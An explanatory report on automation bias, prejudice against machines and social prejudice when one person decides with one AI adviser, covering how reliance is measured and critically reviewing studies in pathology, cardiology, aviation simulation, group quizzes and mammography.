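# Automation bias and prejudice when one person decides with one AI adviser

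## What are dyadic designs, automation bias and the two kinds of prejudice?

Many AI systems give advice and leave the decision to a person. For example, a doctor reads a scan alongside a program's diagnosis, a recruiter reviews applications that software has scored, or a judge sets bail after seeing a computed risk of reoffending. When one person receives advice from one AI system and makes the final decision, researchers call the arrangement a dyadic design, from "dyad", meaning a pair. Hospitals and armies favour it partly because it keeps a person responsible, and partly because they hope the pair will do better than either member alone.

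A person can trust an AI adviser too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other available information, even when the output is wrong. Prejudice against the machine means trusting advice less because a machine gave it, whatever the quality of the advice. Cabitza, Campagner and Simone (2021) argued in *The need to move away from agential-AI* that the dyadic design can itself trigger both. Other researchers ask whether machine advice worsens prejudice against the people being judged, such as applicants and defendants. Answering these questions requires measurement, but two studies can report very different rates of "over-reliance" for people who behaved identically.

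### The three steps

A routine task in pathology shows how a dyadic design works. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in images of tissue were tumour cells. The estimate matters because genetic tests on the tissue need enough tumour DNA to work, and for direct DNA sequencing the threshold is 25%. A pathologist who overestimates a sample that is below the threshold may send it for a test that wrongly comes back negative.

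The expert first looks at the image alone and makes a first judgement, say 20%. A program that detects and classifies the cells then gives its advice by displaying its own figure, say 40%. Knowing both figures, the expert makes the final decision. An expert who settles on 30% has moved halfway from their first figure to the program's and has crossed the threshold for deciding whether the sample goes for sequencing.

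The time between the steps can vary. Rosbach and colleagues left two weeks between the unaided round and the round with advice so that the experts would not remember their answers. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran all three steps in a single screen exercise. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the taper of the wings, the wing tips and the tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then saw a recommendation and could confirm or change their answer.

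An interaction protocol is the fixed order of steps in which people and AI contribute to a decision. Both experiments used a human-first protocol, in which the person sees the advice only after recording a judgement. In an AI-first protocol, the person sees the advice from the start. Software often works this way in practice, but without a first judgement on record, researchers can't tell whether the advice changed the person's mind. They therefore mostly choose the human-first order. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 collected a decision both before and after the advice.

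### Automation bias

The term "automation bias" comes from aviation. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) use as their standard a 1998 study of pilots by Mosier and colleagues, who described people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". That is, the pilot relies on the machine's prompt instead of checking the instruments. This leads to two kinds of error.

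A commission error is following a machine's wrong recommendation. In a simulated engine fire that Mosier and colleagues staged in 1992, an automated checklist displayed an instruction to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of the pilots did so, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the instruction. A quarter of pilots using a traditional checklist also shut down the wrong engine.

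An omission error occurs when a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a pilot using autopilot may fail to correct a slow drift in altitude because no alert sounds, even though the altimeter shows that the plane has left its planned altitude. Similarly, a doctor may miss a tumour because the software did not mark it.

In both examples, something should have put the pilot on guard. For Jovchevski and colleagues, a pilot who obeys a faulty navigation instruction exhibits automation bias only if there is contrary evidence to hand, such as a discrepancy on the instruments. They would also exclude errors by operators whose workload made checking impossible. They distinguish a weak form of the bias, in which the person never looks at the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the person sees it and follows the machine anyway. They regard the weak form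 as close to negligence and the strong form as deference to the machine. Counting right and wrong answers cannot distinguish the two forms, because both lead to the same final decision.

When Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias, they excluded rounds in which one of the aircraft's three identifying features was completely hidden, because participants could not verify the advice in those rounds. Their aid also gave a recommendation in every round in which participants could change their minds. The experiment could therefore reveal commission errors but not omission errors, which occur only when the aid gives no recommendation.

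The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable users are for the outcome. The definition does not imply that a person is equally biased in every job.

### Two kinds of prejudice

Cabitza and colleagues use "prejudice" to mean prejudice against the machine, a tendency to reject what an AI system suggests. They describe it as the opposite of automation bias. Many other researchers call much the same behaviour algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, whose combat system correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988. The crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output and shot the aircraft down.

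Still, rejecting correct advice does not by itself prove prejudice against the machine. The person may have trusted their own eyes, or may give little weight to anyone's advice. People typically move only about 30% of the way towards another person's advice, according to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite. Showing that the source matters requires presenting the same advice to some people as a machine's and to others as a human's. Kahn and colleagues made this comparison by attributing the recommendation to either an AI or a human analyst. If people reject both equally often, they may be stubborn or overconfident, but they are not prejudiced against the machine.

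Studies of hiring and of the courts usually examine social prejudice instead, which means judging people by a stereotype of their group, such as their race, gender or origin. A machine can contribute to it by giving advice that already reflects the stereotype. Even when the advice is sound, a person can introduce prejudice through selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype they already hold. For example, a judge might accept the machine's "high risk" verdict for 80 of 100 defendants from one ethnic group and for 60 of 100 from another, even though the advice is equally good for both. The overall acceptance rate of 70% looks unremarkable, and the prejudice appears only when someone splits the figures by group.

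Prejudice against the machine is directed at software, while social prejudice is directed at people. Having one does not imply having the other. A recruiter who ignores every computer ranking on principle may treat applicants fairly or unfairly, and so may a recruiter who loves the software. Both kinds of prejudice are relevant when one person decides with one machine, so this report uses their full names from here on to avoid confusion.

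### A hundred cases

To see how researchers measure reliance, suppose a person and a machine separately judge whether each of 100 tissue samples reaches the 25% threshold. The machine is right in 80 cases, and the person, working alone, is right in 70. Both are right in 60 cases, only the machine is right in 20, only the person is right in 10, and both are wrong in 10.

The person now sees the advice. Where the two agree, the person keeps the answer. Where they disagree, the person sometimes switches.

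| Who was right before the advice | Cases | Switches to the machine's answer | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Only the person | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Only the machine | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 18 | 76 |

The final score is 76, better than the person's 70 and worse than the machine's 80.

Automation bias can be measured by harmful switches, which are changes from a correct first judgement to a wrong final decision after wrong advice. The person had 10 opportunities for such a switch and made 6, a rate of 60%. It can also be measured by over-reliance, the share of cases with wrong advice in which the final decision agrees with the advice. The machine was wrong 20 times, and the final decision matched its wrong answer in 16 of those cases, or 80%. The over-reliance count is higher because it includes 10 cases in which the person had already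 made the same mistake alone. The advice did not cause those errors, though it may have removed a reason to reconsider.

The same thing happens with correct advice, where the error is refusing it. The person refused it in 8 of the 20 cases where only the machine was right, or 40%. Under-reliance, the share of all cases with correct advice in which the final decision departs from the advice, is 8 of 80, or 10%. The additional 60 cases are those in which person and machine agreed on the right answer, so there was nothing to refuse.

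Two researchers can therefore describe the same 100 decisions by the same person differently. One reports over-reliance of 80% and under-reliance of 10%, which describes someone who accepts nearly all of the AI's advice. The other looks only at the disagreements and reports that the person gave way to wrong advice 60% of the time and held out against right advice 40% of the time, which makes the person seem rather torn.

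### Why the published rates do not compare

Researchers have not agreed on which of these to use. The person's first answer, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible patterns, and researchers disagree about which patterns to count and what to divide the count by. Natali, Marconi and colleagues, in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, use "automation bias" only for right, wrong, wrong, where a person who was initially correct gets incorrect advice and makes an incorrect final decision. They call wrong, right, wrong "conservatism bias". Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten measured reliance over all cases, as over-reliance and under-reliance do, and ten looked only at cases where the person first disagreed with the machine. The remaining two gave each of the eight patterns its own label.

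Measures with the same name can also be calculated differently. Raees and Papangelis explain over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, which would be 80% in the example. But the formula in their appendix counts only changes from right to wrong and divides them by all initial disagreements, which gives 6 of 30, or 20%. Rosbach and colleagues divide the harmful switches by all assessments made with advice, whether the advice was right or wrong.

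| What the figure counts | Example | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful switches, out of all cases | 6 of 100 | 6% |
| Harmful switches, out of all initial disagreements | 6 of 30 | 20% |
| Harmful switches, out of cases where only the person was right | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Over-reliance | 16 of 20 | 80% |

Figures of 7% in one study and 80% in another may differ only because the studies calculated their percentages with different denominators, so the gap alone doesn't show that the second group was more gullible.

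Converting one figure into another usually requires the raw counts, because the rates also depend on factors other than how people treat advice. Suppose a less skilled person is at first right in only 5 of the 20 cases where the machine is wrong, and gives way at the same rate as before, 60%. That person makes 3 harmful switches and had already made the same error as the machine in the other 15 cases. Over-reliance rises to 18 of 20, or 90%, with no change in susceptibility. The share of all cases has its own weakness, since it shrinks when the machine errs less often, and in many experiments the researchers set the error rate. Natali and colleagues, for example, scripted a simulated assistant to give 6 wrong answers in 19 puzzles.

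Numerical estimates call for a different measure again, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The pathologist who began at 20%, saw 40% and settled on 30% has a weight of 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. Rosbach and colleagues found an average of 0.51, using a variant that cannot fall outside that range. The weight measures how far people moved, not whether they should have. Moving halfway was a mistake if the true figure was 20%, and not far enough if it was 40%. Moving about halfway is generally reasonable when the advice is independent and of good quality, so a weight near 0.5 is weak evidence of bias.

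### Better overall, and biased all the same

In the example, the advice helped overall. It corrected 12 wrong decisions and caused 6 harmful switches, so the number of correct decisions rose from 70 to 76. The average can rise by six points even when the advice causes many errors that would not have occurred without it, and the higher average does not help a patient harmed by one of those errors.

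In the example, the person switched in 6 of 10 cases when the machine was wrong and in 12 of 20 when it was right, which is 60% both times. Someone who could tell good advice from bad would have switched more often when the machine was right, and with perfect discernment the pair would have scored 90. Someone with no discernment would have done better to follow the machine every time, which would have scored 80 with an over-reliance rate of 100%. Low over-reliance is therefore a poor goal on its own. Under the condition that Jovchevski and colleagues insist on, the six harmful switches count as bias only if the person had evidence available that the machine was wrong.

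The pathology experiment shows the same mixture with real experts. Their average error in estimating the true percentage fell with advice from 13.6 points to 11.7 without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 under time pressure. Yet in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, an expert who had first placed the sample on the correct side of the 25% line, which matters for sequencing, followed wrong advice to the other side. Correct advice moved an expert from the wrong side to the correct one in only 29 assessments.

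The AI's advice may not have caused all of the 38. The two rounds were two weeks apart, and an expert who looks twice at a borderline sample may give two different answers even without advice. Rosbach and colleagues had no comparison group that repeated the task without advice, so they cannot separate the effect of the advice from ordinary inconsistency.

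## Why has the pairing of one person with one machine been blamed?

Each pathologist in the tumour-cell experiment worked alone with one program, and some followed it to the wrong side of the 25% line. Cabitza and colleagues blame this arrangement. They argue that designers encourage both automation bias and prejudice against the machine when they present it as an agent with its own opinion and put one person in front of it. They call a machine in that role "agential AI". Their evidence comes from two experiments and two industry case studies, and they propose a different role for AI in expert work.

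### How the argument runs

The argument starts from computer-supported cooperative work, a field that studies how people use technology together. Its researchers hold that experts rarely decide alone, even when only one of them signs the decision. A doctor reading a scan draws on what her colleagues have taught her, how her department usually handles such cases, and perhaps a quick answer from someone nearby. Little of this is written down. Cabitza and colleagues therefore treat knowledge as something a group does, and stored data as only a trace of it. A hospital's records, for example, contain the diagnosis the doctors settled on but little of the discussion behind it.

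A machine learning system learns from those traces. If its designers have it answer as a colleague would, with a single diagnosis and perhaps a percentage, the doctor gets a conclusion without the context she needs to judge whether it suits this patient. She could ask a human colleague for reasons and argue back, but she can do little with the machine's answer except accept or reject it. On this account, that narrow choice causes both automation bias and prejudice against the machine.

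Cabitza and colleagues argue that explanations can reinforce the biases they might be expected to remedy. Explanations give a doctor reasons to challenge, but a persuasive reason can also make wrong advice more convincing. They also object to treating the machine as an agent, because this encourages developers to chase small gains in its accuracy when they should be checking how well the whole decision turns out.

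The article varies in how much it blames the pairing. It first says the biases "may be intrinsic" to the dyadic design, but later says agential AI has become the main source of harm.

The weakest step in this account is the claim that the user can only obey or reject the machine's advice. The pathologists moved on average about halfway towards the program's figure, so they were treating it as one piece of evidence among others. A doctor making a yes-or-no diagnosis can't choose a value in between, but she can still look at the scan again when the machine's answer differs from hers. The account also fits commission errors better than omission errors, because in an omission error the machine gives no verdict to obey.

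### Two allies who disagree

Cabitza and colleagues cite two earlier critics of the phrase "human in the loop", which usually describes a person who supervises or approves what a machine does. In *Human Centered AI* (2021), the computer scientist Shneiderman recalls debating Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab in 1997. Maes wanted software agents that would act on their own initiative, using information about their users' interests. Shneiderman wanted software that people could understand and control. He still does, and he expects successful future products to be "supertools and active appliances" instead of teammates. To him, "human in the loop" suggests that designers would prefer a system without people and have grudgingly added a control panel. His alternative slogan is "Humans in the group; computers in the loop."

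Malone, a professor of management at MIT, makes a proposal that sounds almost the same in *Cyber Human Teamwork*, an excerpt from his 2018 book *Superminds*. He points out that groups of people already do most things, so designers should add computers to those groups where computers would help. But he doesn't object to treating machines as agents. He imagines human and machine agents working on the same problem, sometimes without the humans knowing or caring which kind they are dealing with. In a 2024 interview with Asian Management Insights, *Superminds at Work*, he called AI an "increasingly valuable partner" in human groups, whereas Shneiderman rejects the word "partner".

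The disagreement matters because it separates two complaints that Cabitza and colleagues treat as one. The first is that the machine acts as an agent, and the second is that the person works with it alone.

| | Machine as an agent | Machine as a tool |
|---|---|---|
| One person | A diagnosis program that gives a doctor its verdict | A digital camera with AI inside |
| A group | Malone's mixed teams of people and machines | The shared tools that Cabitza and colleagues propose |

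Shneiderman's own example is a camera that contains a good deal of AI but still lets the user take the picture they want. He evidently doesn't object to one person using one device, and in his essay he makes an argument about design and reports no experiment on pairs. Malone's mixed teams would satisfy someone who worries only about the lone user.

A researcher would have to compare individuals with groups, using the same machine in the same role, to show that the pairing is at fault. Showing that the agent role is at fault would require changing the role while keeping the number of people the same.

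### AI as one of a group's shared tools

Cabitza and colleagues propose replacing the single person with a group and the single machine with a set of tools. They call the group a *ba*, a Japanese word meaning roughly "place", which they borrow from the management scholar Ikujiro Nonaka. Its members would be competent people who discuss cases and learn from them together. They would use a "knowledge artifact", a collection of computer tools that they maintain and adapt as they work. A machine learning model would be one of these tools, and its output would be one more thing for the group to discuss.

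They list eight functions for such a system. Imagine three cardiologists discussing a difficult heart trace. Ordinary software would give them one diagnosis. The proposed system could show them the most similar and most different past traces, and let them change a detail, such as the patient's age, to see whether the classification changes. It could also estimate how difficult the experts who labelled the training data would have found this trace, how confident they would have been and how much they would have agreed. If it estimated high difficulty, low confidence and low agreement, the cardiologists would know that the model might have learned from doubtful labels. Another function would record the arguments made for and against each diagnosis.

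The system would not always give a single answer. One method, conformal prediction, produces a list of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The list might hold one diagnosis for a clear trace and three for an ambiguous one. Cabitza and colleagues go further and say that the system's indications should be redundant, incomplete and possibly contradictory, like jigsaw pieces that people have to assemble. A group can't simply follow indications that contradict each other.

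They describe this system but do not test it in any of their four studies. They also admit that groups have their own biases. Members may suppress doubts to preserve agreement (groupthink), leave the effort to others (social loafing), talk each other into more extreme positions, or stick with a failing decision because they have already invested in it. The researchers leave open whether these biases would affect a group using AI, and defer that question to further research.

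In a later version, the group becomes optional. Cabitza and Natali (2022), in *Open, multiple, adjunct. Decision support at the time of relational AI*, want AI to be an "adjunct" that gives a second opinion only after a person or small team has recorded a decision. Under this human-first protocol, pairing one person with one machine is acceptable. They also want some deliberate inefficiency, such as waiting times or questions about how sure the user is, to keep people thinking. They concede that this could make a system less pleasant to use, so that fewer people adopt it.

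Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) tested contradictory indications in a small study, *From Oracular to Judicial*. They asked 16 spine surgeons and radiologists to look for vertebral fractures in 18 difficult X-rays. After recording a first decision, each clinician saw two maps of the image highlighting the areas that supported opposite diagnoses. Experienced clinicians improved significantly on the complex cases, while less experienced ones benefited less, possibly because the two maps were too much to take in. The study compared each clinician's decisions before and after seeing the maps, so it doesn't show whether two opposing maps work better than one ordinary recommendation. Each clinician was also still working alone with one system.

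### Three heart traces and two wrong diagnoses

The first experiment in the 2021 article concerns electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Cabitza and colleagues sent clinicians an online questionnaire. In its fictional scenario, the clinician's hospital had acquired a certified AI system with an accuracy of about 96–97%. A senior cardiologist with 26 years' experience reading ECGs had disagreed with the system on three cases and wanted second opinions. For each case, the clinician saw the ECG, a short clinical description, the colleague's diagnosis and the AI's diagnosis, and could confirm either diagnosis or reject both.

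Both diagnoses were always wrong. The researchers randomly attributed one to the colleague and the other to the AI, and they varied which one the clinician read first. Any consistent preference for the human's diagnosis must therefore come from the label.

The clinicians accepted one of the two wrong diagnoses in 70% of their answers and rejected both in the other 30%. When they accepted one, they chose the diagnosis labelled as a colleague's 57% of the time and the one labelled as an AI's 43% of the time. They also rated the AI-labelled diagnoses as less plausible on a four-point scale.

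Expertise helped readers reject both diagnoses. Cardiologists did so 35% of the time and other clinicians 18%, while more experienced readers did so 50% of the time and less experienced readers 25%. Less skilled readers rated the AI's diagnoses as more reliable than skilled readers did, and women rated them as more reliable than men did.

The researchers infer from these ratings that women and less skilled readers may come to rely on AI too much. The evidence for this is weak for women. Gender made no significant difference to how often a reader accepted one of the wrong diagnoses, and the article doesn't report how often women and men chose the one with the AI label. The two differences in ratings have p-values of 0.045 and 0.048, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05. Because the researchers tested several characteristics, one or two such results could easily be due to chance.

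The evidence for a preference for the human label is fragile too. Its p-value is 0.044, meaning a gap this large would turn up about four times in a hundred if the label made no difference. The test assumes the answers are independent, but each clinician gave several, and someone who dislikes computers will probably dislike them in all three cases.

The article is also inconsistent about the number of participants, giving 73 clinicians in the description of the method and 75 in the results. A summary table lists all 75 as cardiologists, although the analysis compares cardiologists with other specialists. Three ECGs read by 75 people would produce at most 225 answers, yet the article reports 246. These inconsistencies don't necessarily change the result, but they make it harder to check.

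If the 57–43 split is real, it is evidence of prejudice against the machine. But the competing human advice came from a very senior specialist, and clinicians might have been less impressed by a second-year colleague. The distrust also did no harm here, because both diagnoses were wrong.

The 70% figure is weaker evidence of automation bias than it seems. Some clinicians would have made the same mistake without any advice, particularly on cases that two cardiologists had picked out for them. Four months later, the researchers sent out a second survey with the same ECGs but no diagnoses, to find out whether the advice had influenced the readers or merely matched their own opinion. The article describes this survey but gives no results from it. Clinicians also accepted wrong diagnoses more often when these were attributed to a human than when they were attributed to a machine.

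The experiment has a more basic problem as evidence against pairing one person with one machine, because each participant had two advisers, a human and a machine, whose advice conflicted. Contradictory indications are part of the proposed cure, but most of the time the clinicians picked one adviser and went along with it. They couldn't discuss the case with anyone, so the experiment doesn't refute the proposal, but it gives no reason to think that contradiction alone makes people think harder. It also has no comparison condition, such as a group or a tool that withholds its verdict.

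Cabitza and colleagues conclude from the experiment that trust in such systems may depend less on the machine than on its users. If so, changing the users, or matching the system to them, might help more than ending the pairing. Two of the three researchers have since moved in that direction. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) analysed four medical studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions to measure how far AI changes the decisions of different kinds of user. They aim to improve the performance of "the human-AI dyad" by fitting the system to the person.

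### Six teams and a geography quiz

The second experiment does compare different arrangements. Cabitza and colleagues gave 200 students of human-computer interaction a qualifying geography quiz and used the scores to form six teams. Each team then answered 24 multiple-choice questions over a video call. For each question, the members first answered separately, then the team gave a final answer under one of three protocols.

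In the two agent teams, members took turns being responsible for the final answer. That member could consult an AI, which the researchers had said was as accurate as the best person on the team. If the member and the AI disagreed, the member could ask a teammate for a second opinion. In the two prompt teams, the AI gave its advice and then everyone discussed the question for a limited time. The other two teams had no AI and discussed each question freely.

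| | AI as agent | AI as prompt for discussion | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members in each team | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Accuracy of the AI | 85% | 46% | – |
| Average in the qualifying quiz | 67.3% | 43.8% | 40.9% |
| Average of members' separate answers | 37% | 34.3% | 47.8% |
| Average final score | 62.5% | 54% | 73% |
| Final score of each team | 58%, 67% | 54%, 54% | 88%, 58% |

The teams without AI did best, although their members had the lowest scores in the qualifying quiz. Cabitza and colleagues conclude that discussion matters more than any AI support, and that AI may be more useful as a trigger for discussion than as an oracle.

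Each protocol had only two teams, and the 73% average for the teams without AI combines scores of 21 and 14 out of 24. The lower score is the same as that of the weaker agent team. The higher-scoring team was also strong before anyone spoke. Its members' separate answers were right 53% of the time on average, and one member scored 72% alone, while nobody in the other five teams scored above 54%.

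Teams can differ in ways that a geography quiz doesn't measure. In the interview with Asian Management Insights, Malone describes research in which a group's performance across many tasks depended only weakly on its members' average intelligence, and more on how well they read other people's feelings and whether a few of them dominated the conversation. With two teams for each protocol, a chance mix of personalities in one team can decide the result.

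The teams using the two protocols also differed in other ways. The agent teams had three members, the strongest quiz scores and an AI that was right 85% of the time. The prompt teams had five members, weaker scores and an AI that was wrong more often than right. A large difference in performance could therefore have come from the protocol, the people or the software. The agent teams scored higher, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 1 after correction for multiple comparisons). The only significant difference in final scores was between the prompt teams and the teams without AI (p = 0.026). Taken at face value, that counts against using AI to prompt discussion, at least when the AI is this inaccurate.

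When the researchers say that the prompt teams improved more than the agent teams, they are comparing final scores with scores on the qualifying quiz. By that measure the prompt teams gained about 10 points and the agent teams lost about 5. But the quiz mixed questions of various levels, while the team session used only medium and hard ones. The agent teams also contained the top scorers among 200 students, some of whom had probably been lucky and would do worse on any second test. In the team session, the answers they gave separately, before consulting the AI, were right only 37% of the time, so the AI can hardly have caused that drop.

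The separate answers are a fairer baseline, since they concern the same questions on the same day. Measured from there, the order reverses:

- The agent teams rose from 37% to 62.5%, a gain of 25.5 points.
- The prompt teams rose from 34.3% to 54%, a gain of 19.7 points.
- The teams without AI rose from 47.8% to 73%, a gain of 25.2 points.

The claim that discussion with AI improved the teams more than an agent did depends entirely on the choice of baseline. This doesn't vindicate AI as an agent, because the agent teams had help from a much better AI and should have gained more.

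The agent teams scored 62.5%, while someone who copied the AI every time would have scored about 85%. Either the teams often chose not to consult the AI or they overruled it when it was right, so too much obedience was probably not their main problem. The article doesn't report how often they asked for advice, followed wrong advice or refused correct advice. The experiment therefore measures only accuracy, and the researchers infer automation bias and prejudice against the machine as possible reasons for it. They also write that group discussion can outperform "super-human AI", but only one team, with 88%, scored higher than the better of the two AIs.

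The article is also inconsistent about the number of players. According to the text, the researchers selected 16, but the tables list 26, which is also the total for two teams of three and four teams of five.

All six teams in the quiz still finished with a higher score than their best member had achieved separately. In the most striking case, a prompt team reached 54% after discussion, although its best member had scored 33% alone and its AI was right 46% of the time. People seem to gain something from discussion that neither they nor the machine had at the start. That is a good reason to study groups, but it doesn't show that a person working with a machine is biased because they lack a group. Natali and colleagues nevertheless cite the quiz as showing that groups with AI have an advantage over pairs. Their own later experiment is a much better test because it gives both the same puzzles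 and the same AI.

### Two industrial projects

Cabitza and colleagues base their two case studies from a large multinational IT company on earlier publications and on discussions with a key member of the project teams. Both concern appropriation, the process by which people make a new tool part of their own way of working.

In one project, developers built a tool to tell sales staff which clients were likely to leave within six months. An early version used a simple formula with one predictive feature, and sellers could work out from the data why a client was on the list. The developers then replaced the formula with a machine learning model that was right about more than 90% of the clients it flagged. Nobody could explain in plain language how the model reached its predictions, and it didn't suggest what a seller should do about them. Clients also disappeared from the list for no reason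 the sellers could see. The sellers eventually stopped using the tool.

The sellers rejected the machine's advice, but not obviously out of prejudice against the machine. A seller who ignores a warning because it gives no hint of what to do next has a reasonable complaint about the product. The simple formula was also a machine's output, and the sellers could at least check it. Between the two versions, the model became more accurate and much harder to understand, while the relation between seller and software did not change. The case is therefore evidence against opaque models more than against pairing one person with one machine.

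The other project gives the argument better support. Its users were specialists called architects, who designed IT systems to meet long, complicated requests from clients. The software classified the contents of each request and looked for the best configuration. It missed unstated connections between requirements and handled repeated passages inconsistently. When a client changed a requirement, the software recorded the change but not the reason for it. The architects also complained that it took no account of their frequent conference calls, where they swapped tips and adjustments. They were keen on the project and suggested improvements, such as showing how uncertain each classification was and why. The project ended anyway, partly because the architects could not get the software to work well enough in their setting.

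As the theory predicts, the difficulty arose because expertise was spread across a group, much of it existed only in conversation, and the software had no access to it. But the architects already had the group that the theory prescribes, and the tool still failed even though they could talk to each other. Neither project recorded how often anyone followed wrong advice or refused good advice.

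## How often do people follow wrong advice from a machine, and why?

To count such errors, researchers need an experiment in which they know when the machine is wrong. Skitka described one with 80 students in *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s. Each student completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target, which needed constant attention. They also had to press the right button whenever their plane passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone, which happened 100 times in all.

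Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and named the button to press. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. Skitka told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the map and gauges were always right. Anyone who checked the instruments could therefore avoid both kinds of error.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

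| Events | Number | Right with the aid | Right without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave a correct instruction | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Aid gave no alert | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The "about 6" is the total minus the two figures above it. In the row for missing alerts, Skitka counted pressing any button, even the wrong one, as noticing the event. That may be why students without the aid look almost perfect in that row but less so on the 88 ordinary events.

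In her discussion, Skitka puts accuracy on the six unannounced events at 97% without the aid and 65% with it. The 65% doesn't match her averages. People with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, which makes their accuracy 59%, and the group's scores add up to its total of 88.67 only with that figure. She may have confused accuracy with the rate of commission errors, which averaged 3.92 of six, or 65%.

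The aid still produced a net gain of five correct responses, with about 11 more on the ordinary events and about six fewer on the 12 events where it failed. But a student who did only what the aid instructed would have scored 88, and the actual students did hardly better even though they also had perfect instruments.

### Why people follow wrong advice

Skitka's students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underrated it, so excessive trust does not seem to explain their errors. The aid announced 94% of events and its instructions were right 94% of the time, but the students guessed 81% and 82% on average. Researchers have proposed several other explanations, and more than one may be true.

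People may follow a machine because reading its instruction takes less effort than checking a gauge. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies and links automation bias to a general human tendency to avoid mental work. It cites an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, which concluded that people are more likely to trust a machine too much when its output is hard to check. A very accurate machine can worsen the bias, because people who rarely catch an error stop looking for one.

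The flight simulation only weakly supports this explanation. Students with the aid reported as much difficulty and effort as students without it. They also steered no better, so if they saved effort by ignoring the gauges, they didn't put it into steering.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey explain these errors mainly by attention. When people have several things to do at once, their manual tasks compete for attention with the task the machine is handling, and they overlook the machine's failures. They found this complacency in both novices and experts, and simple practice did not cure it. They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, although in a second experiment by Skitka, students she had explicitly warned about commission errors made fewer of them.

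Divided attention explains automation bias well in pilots, who must fly and monitor instruments at the same time, but less well in a radiologist reading a single scan. Romeo and Conti note that automation bias also occurs when people have only one task, and that it depends more on mental load than on the number of tasks.

A person may also come to regard checking as the machine's job. After the flights, Skitka asked the students whether the aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the map and gauges. Those who agreed more strongly tended to have made more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.Holding a stronger belief that the aid improved their accuracy was also correlated with making more errors, at 0.44 for omission and 0.59 for commission.

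These are the strongest relations in her data, but they come from 39 students who answered after they had finished. Some may have followed the aid for another reason and then described this as handing over responsibility. Students who thought the aid often gave wrong instructions made fewer commission errors (a correlation of −0.44). Suspicion may have made them check, or they may have found more of the aid's mistakes because they checked. At one point Skitka mistakenly reverses this result, writing as if the students who considered the aid most reliable had made the fewest errors.

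The explanations so far are about people who don't look at the contrary evidence. People might also look at it but give it too little weight because the machine disagrees. Jovchevski and colleagues call this the strong form of automation bias. Skitka tested it with written scenarios. In the first, 70 students imagined they were pilots who had just heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer recommended shutting down engine 1, while the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing. She told the students how reliable each source was, for example 50% for the computer and 80% for the gauges, and asked which engine they would shut down. Each student made 18 choices with different reliabilities and levels of risk.

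Skitka scored a choice for the computer as +1 and a choice for the gauges as −1, so a group with no preference for either source would average zero. The students averaged 0.01, and other groups averaged −0.01 in a scenario about an overheating car and 0.04 in one about a nuclear reactor. She concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to check other sources, not because they check them and discount what they see.

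The average for the engine scenario hides a split between students who leaned towards the computer and students who leaned towards the gauges. In the car and reactor scenarios, where one source recommended acting and the other recommended doing nothing, students tended to prefer action. Those deciding whether to shut down the reactor averaged 0.36 (towards the computer) when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 (towards the gauges) when the gauges did, so they leaned towards a shutdown either way. The aid in the flight simulation always told students to press a button, so part of what looked like obedience to a machine may have been a preference for action.

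The scenarios also made good judgement unusually easy by stating that the gauges were right 80% of the time and the computer 50%. People usually have to learn how reliable a source is from experience, and Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, found that doctors do so poorly. An AI system had wrongly classified fictitious patients as either highly or barely sensitive to a treatment. The doctors treated one patient after another and saw results showing that all the patients were equally sensitive, but they still struggled to learn that the classification was wrong. Because these doctors saw the contrary evidence, a failure to look for it cannot explain every error.

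### Does expertise protect people?

Students in a simulator have little knowledge of their own to set against a machine's advice. Dratsch and colleagues tested professionals in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard BI-RADS categories, which indicate how suspicious an image looks. Beside each image was a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

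| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

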